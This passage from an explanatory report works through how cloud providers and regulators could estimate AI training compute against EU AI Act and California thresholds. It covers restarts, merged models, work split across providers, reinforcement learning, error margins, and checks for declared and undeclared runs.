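Under EU guidance, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and all later work on it by the same developer counts as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original training compute, and the model is in the systemic-risk class, the limit is a third of the EU threshold for that class, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

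A provider could therefore measure a job of 4 × 10^24 FLOP perfectly and still face four possible answers:

| What the job did | Figure that matters | Result under EU guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a new model from scratch | 4 × 10^24 in total | Below the threshold |
| Continued the developer's own model, which had already used 7 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 in total | Above the threshold |
| Modified Meta's Llama 3 405B for another company | A third of 3.8 × 10^25, or 1.3 × 10^25 | The company does not take on a developer's duties |
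| Modified a systemic-risk model of unknown compute for another company | 3.3 × 10^24 | The company takes on the duties for systemic-risk models |

The most useful extra record is the job's starting point. A customer could declare which saved model it loaded, if any, and how much compute had already gone into training that model. The provider could check part of this from its storage system, because chips that continue training an existing model have to read its parameters before the first step. That transfer, which training from scratch doesn't need, is 810 gigabytes for a model with 405 billion parameters at two bytes each.

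The records also need to be kept long term. The European Commission expects developers that start below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's life, and a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP could cross it years later through fine-tuning. By then, a provider may have deleted the flow records from the first job.

### Restarts and abandoned runs

When the chips repeat steps after a hardware failure, the first attempt at those steps does not affect the finished model, so there is a good case for not counting it. The provider sees both attempts and therefore overcounts, but the error is small in a well-run cluster. In Meta's Llama 3 run, repeated steps and all other interruptions together took less than a tenth of the time.

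Abandoned runs can cause larger errors. Suppose the customer with 16,384 H100s trains for twenty days, sees too little improvement, and restarts from scratch with different settings for the remaining forty. At 40 percent utilization, the whole lease comes to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but only 2.2 × 10^25 of that went into the finished model. Erben and colleagues recommend ignoring discarded branches because they contribute to general knowledge, not to one model's parameters. The Commission's exemption for research experiments has much the same effect.

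If the customer had instead gone back to a copy from day eighteen, nearly all the work would count. The synchronization traffic would look the same in both cases. Storage records could show that the chips loaded a saved copy, but the provider would also need to know which one. The provider could find this out from a log that gave each saved copy an identifier and recorded which earlier copy it came from.

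### Several jobs that feed one model

Developers sometimes train several versions of a model and combine their weights. A provider that looks at each job separately will undercount the result.

For example, a developer might spend 6 × 10^24 FLOP on a base model, train two copies of it on different subjects with another 3 × 10^24 FLOP each, and average their weights. No single job exceeds 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once and add the extra training of each copy, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. A provider that added the full training compute of each copy would count the base twice and get 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

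It is less clear which compute to count when a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from existing models. Erben and colleagues consider ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each. They recommend counting only the largest, partly because combining models doesn't necessarily create new capabilities, although they admit that a developer could use this rule to hide computation. The guidelines instead include the compute that trained the weights being combined, which suggests a total of 10^26 FLOP. The two approaches differ by a factor of ten, and network measurements can't determine which one applies.

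### Work split between providers

Three cloud companies might each see a job of 6 × 10^24 FLOP from the same customer. If all three jobs trained one model, the total would be 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the EU threshold, but each company would see only a job below it. Erben and colleagues warn that a sufficiently motivated developer could split training this way to avoid oversight.

Scher and Thiergart say that a site with, for example, 5,000 chips could join others in a large covert run, and conclude that verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. If the chips were H100s running at 40 percent utilization, one such site would take about 59 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. Ten such sites could reach California's threshold in the same time, if the slower links between them didn't reduce utilization.

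The companies would need a common customer identifier and a way to match saved models. If a customer moves training from one company to another, they have to transfer the model, so the first company should see a large upload near the end of the customer's lease and the second should see a large download near the start of the new one. Adding the companies' estimates doesn't remove an error they share, such as assuming too high a utilization.

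### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning raises the same problem as private synthetic data. Chips generate the model's attempts at tasks without synchronizing gradients, so a provider that counts only synchronized work will miss the compute they use.

The Commission's guidelines don't specifically mention these attempts, but they count everything that contributes to capabilities. In a similar example about synthetic data, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the computation for all 100. Erben and colleagues would also count attempts that depend on the current state of the model. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning in its total but doesn't specify whether that covers the attempts.

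Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the developer trains on every attempt once, generation adds a third to the training computation. If it trains on only ten of every 100 attempts of equal length, generation takes 200 operations for every 60 in training. The provider would then see gradient traffic for less than a quarter of the total computation.

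AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, was a far more extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, it took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the training would have missed more than 99 percent of the computation.

Language models have probably not reached such ratios, but few developers publish the figures. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta spent about 1 percent as much compute on one part of Llama 3's fine-tuning as on pre-training. They also cite an estimate that later training used about 20 percent of the total compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Missing a fifth of the total is a smaller error than the uncertainty in utilization, but it could still put an estimate below the threshold when the true figure is above it. If a provider counted 9 × 10^24 FLOP but missed a fifth of the total,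 the true figure would be about 1.1 × 10^25.

The provider could use all the billed chip-hours instead, but it would then probably overcount, because chips usually achieve a lower utilization when generating text. The speed that Meta published for serving Llama works out to roughly a quarter of an H100's 16-bit peak. Suppose the customer with 16,384 chips uses 4,096 for training at 40 percent utilization and the rest for generating attempts at 25 percent. Over sixty days:

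| What the provider counts | Estimated compute |
|---|---|
| Only the chips that synchronize gradients | 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| All chips, at 40 percent utilization | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Each group at its own utilization | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |

The first estimate puts the model below the EU threshold, but the model is actually well above it. To correct the estimate, the provider would need to know how many chips were generating attempts for the same model. Network records could help identify them, because the training chips have to send them updated parameters, while chips that only serve users wouldn't normally receive a complete new model repeatedly. The number of generated tokens would help even more, since the provider could multiply it by twice the number of active parameters to estimate the compute used for generation, but only the customer has that record.

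### When an estimate settles the case

If an estimate is accurate to within a factor of k, the true total lies between the estimate divided by k and the estimate multiplied by k. The estimate is enough to determine whether the total exceeds a threshold only if that whole range is on one side of it, which means the estimate must be below threshold ÷ k or above threshold × k.

With k = 2, an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 gives a range of 1.9 × 10^25 to 7.6 × 10^25, which is entirely above the EU threshold and below California's. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 gives a range of 4 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25. This range includes the EU threshold, so the estimate doesn't establish whether the job exceeded it. The provider's estimate would have to be accurate to within a factor of 1.25 to show that this job was below the threshold.

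| Accuracy | Undecided under EU law | Undecided in California | What 3.8 × 10^25 settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 30 percent | 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 | Both |
| k = 2 | 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Both |
| k = 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | EU only |
| k = 10 | 10^24 to 10^26 | 10^25 to 10^27 | Neither |

The first row is the margin that the Commission allows developers, so even an honest developer's estimate may not settle a close case. The two thresholds are a factor of ten apart, so an estimate can show that a model is above the lower one and below the higher one only if k is less than the square root of ten, or about 3.2.

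Erben and colleagues give some evidence on what k might be. They compared hardware-based and parameter-based estimates for 23 models, and the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Their geometric mean (the square root of their product) would then differ from each by a factor of about 1.2. But both methods can be wrong even when they agree, and a provider has less information than people who work from developers' publications. A k of 2 is reasonable for a dense model on known chips in a known number format. A provider that also has to guess the format should use a larger k.

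Missing jobs don't fit into this range, because they can only raise the total. If the provider later discovers more work, it could overturn a finding that a model is below the threshold, but not a finding that it is above, provided that enough of the original job counts. For the run estimated at 3.8 × 10^25, the top of the range is 2.4 × 10^25 short of California's threshold. Another 17 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilization would close that gap.

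The lines may also move. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26, which would put this run below both.

### Checking a declaration

Once a developer has declared a model, a regulator can check whether the declared numbers are consistent with each other and with the provider's records, instead of estimating the model's compute from scratch. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers include the training time, the number and type of chips, the expected utilization and the basic architecture when they notify the Commission.

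Suppose Meta had declared only 9 × 10^24 FLOP for the main Llama run. With 405 billion parameters, that would mean 3.7 trillion tokens, or about 220,000 steps at a batch size of 16.8 million. At 6.2 seconds per step, training would have taken 16 days, but the provider would have counted bursts for 67 days. Meta could have claimed a batch size of only 4 million tokens to make the figures agree. That would imply that its chips ran at less than 10 percent of their peak, about half the lowest utilization among the published runs in the previous section. The regulator would then have good reason to ask for the training logs.

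A smaller lie would be harder to catch. If Meta had declared half the true total, the implied utilization would have been about 20 percent, which some recent runs have had. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing the developer's own figures can't detect a carefully constructed fraud, because the developer could invent consistent numbers. The provider's records make such a fraud harder, since the developer can't choose the number of chip-hours on the bill and would have to alter its traffic to change the byte count.

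It is unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand these records from cloud companies. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative, in which developers ask their cloud companies for data to support their declarations. Honest developers might welcome this, but it won't help find a developer that has declared nothing.

### Finding an undeclared run

To find an undeclared run, a regulator first has to know where to look. It has no declared parameter count, number format or batch size, and it may not know which jobs belong together. A provider that searches all its customers' traffic can identify large synchronized groups, but it must then estimate their compute with a large k and ask about every case that might cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues therefore rely mostly on other evidence to find undeclared runs.

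They suggest requiring cloud companies to identify large customers, and mapping large clusters from public announcements, chip sales and required disclosures. A regulator could add satellite images and energy data. The disclosures could follow the revoked US executive order, which required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The 16,384 chips in the Llama example reach only a sixth of that reporting threshold, but they could cross the EU threshold in 18 days. A register meant to find all the relevant developers would need a much lower reporting threshold.

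Regulators could also compare a released model's test results with those of models whose compute is known. They could then look more closely at any model that performed unusually well for its declared compute, or any undeclared model that matched the best ones. This requires no access to the data center, but better methods can also raise scores. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 percent with only about 2 percent more compute. A good score therefore justifies further inquiry but doesn't prove that a run was hidden. Employees could provide more direct evidence, and EU whistleblower protections already apply to reports of AI Act violations.

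Scher and Thiergart describe another consistency check, which could be used to search for hidden runs. An operator would declare everything its chips did, and the verifier would confirm enough of it to show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a violation. For the sixty-day lease, the operator would have to account for about 88 percent of the 23.6 million H100-hours, since the rest could not reach the EU threshold even at the 16-bit peak. With ten clusters of that size, it would have to account for almost 99 percent, because the unexplained hours at all ten could have gone into training the same model.
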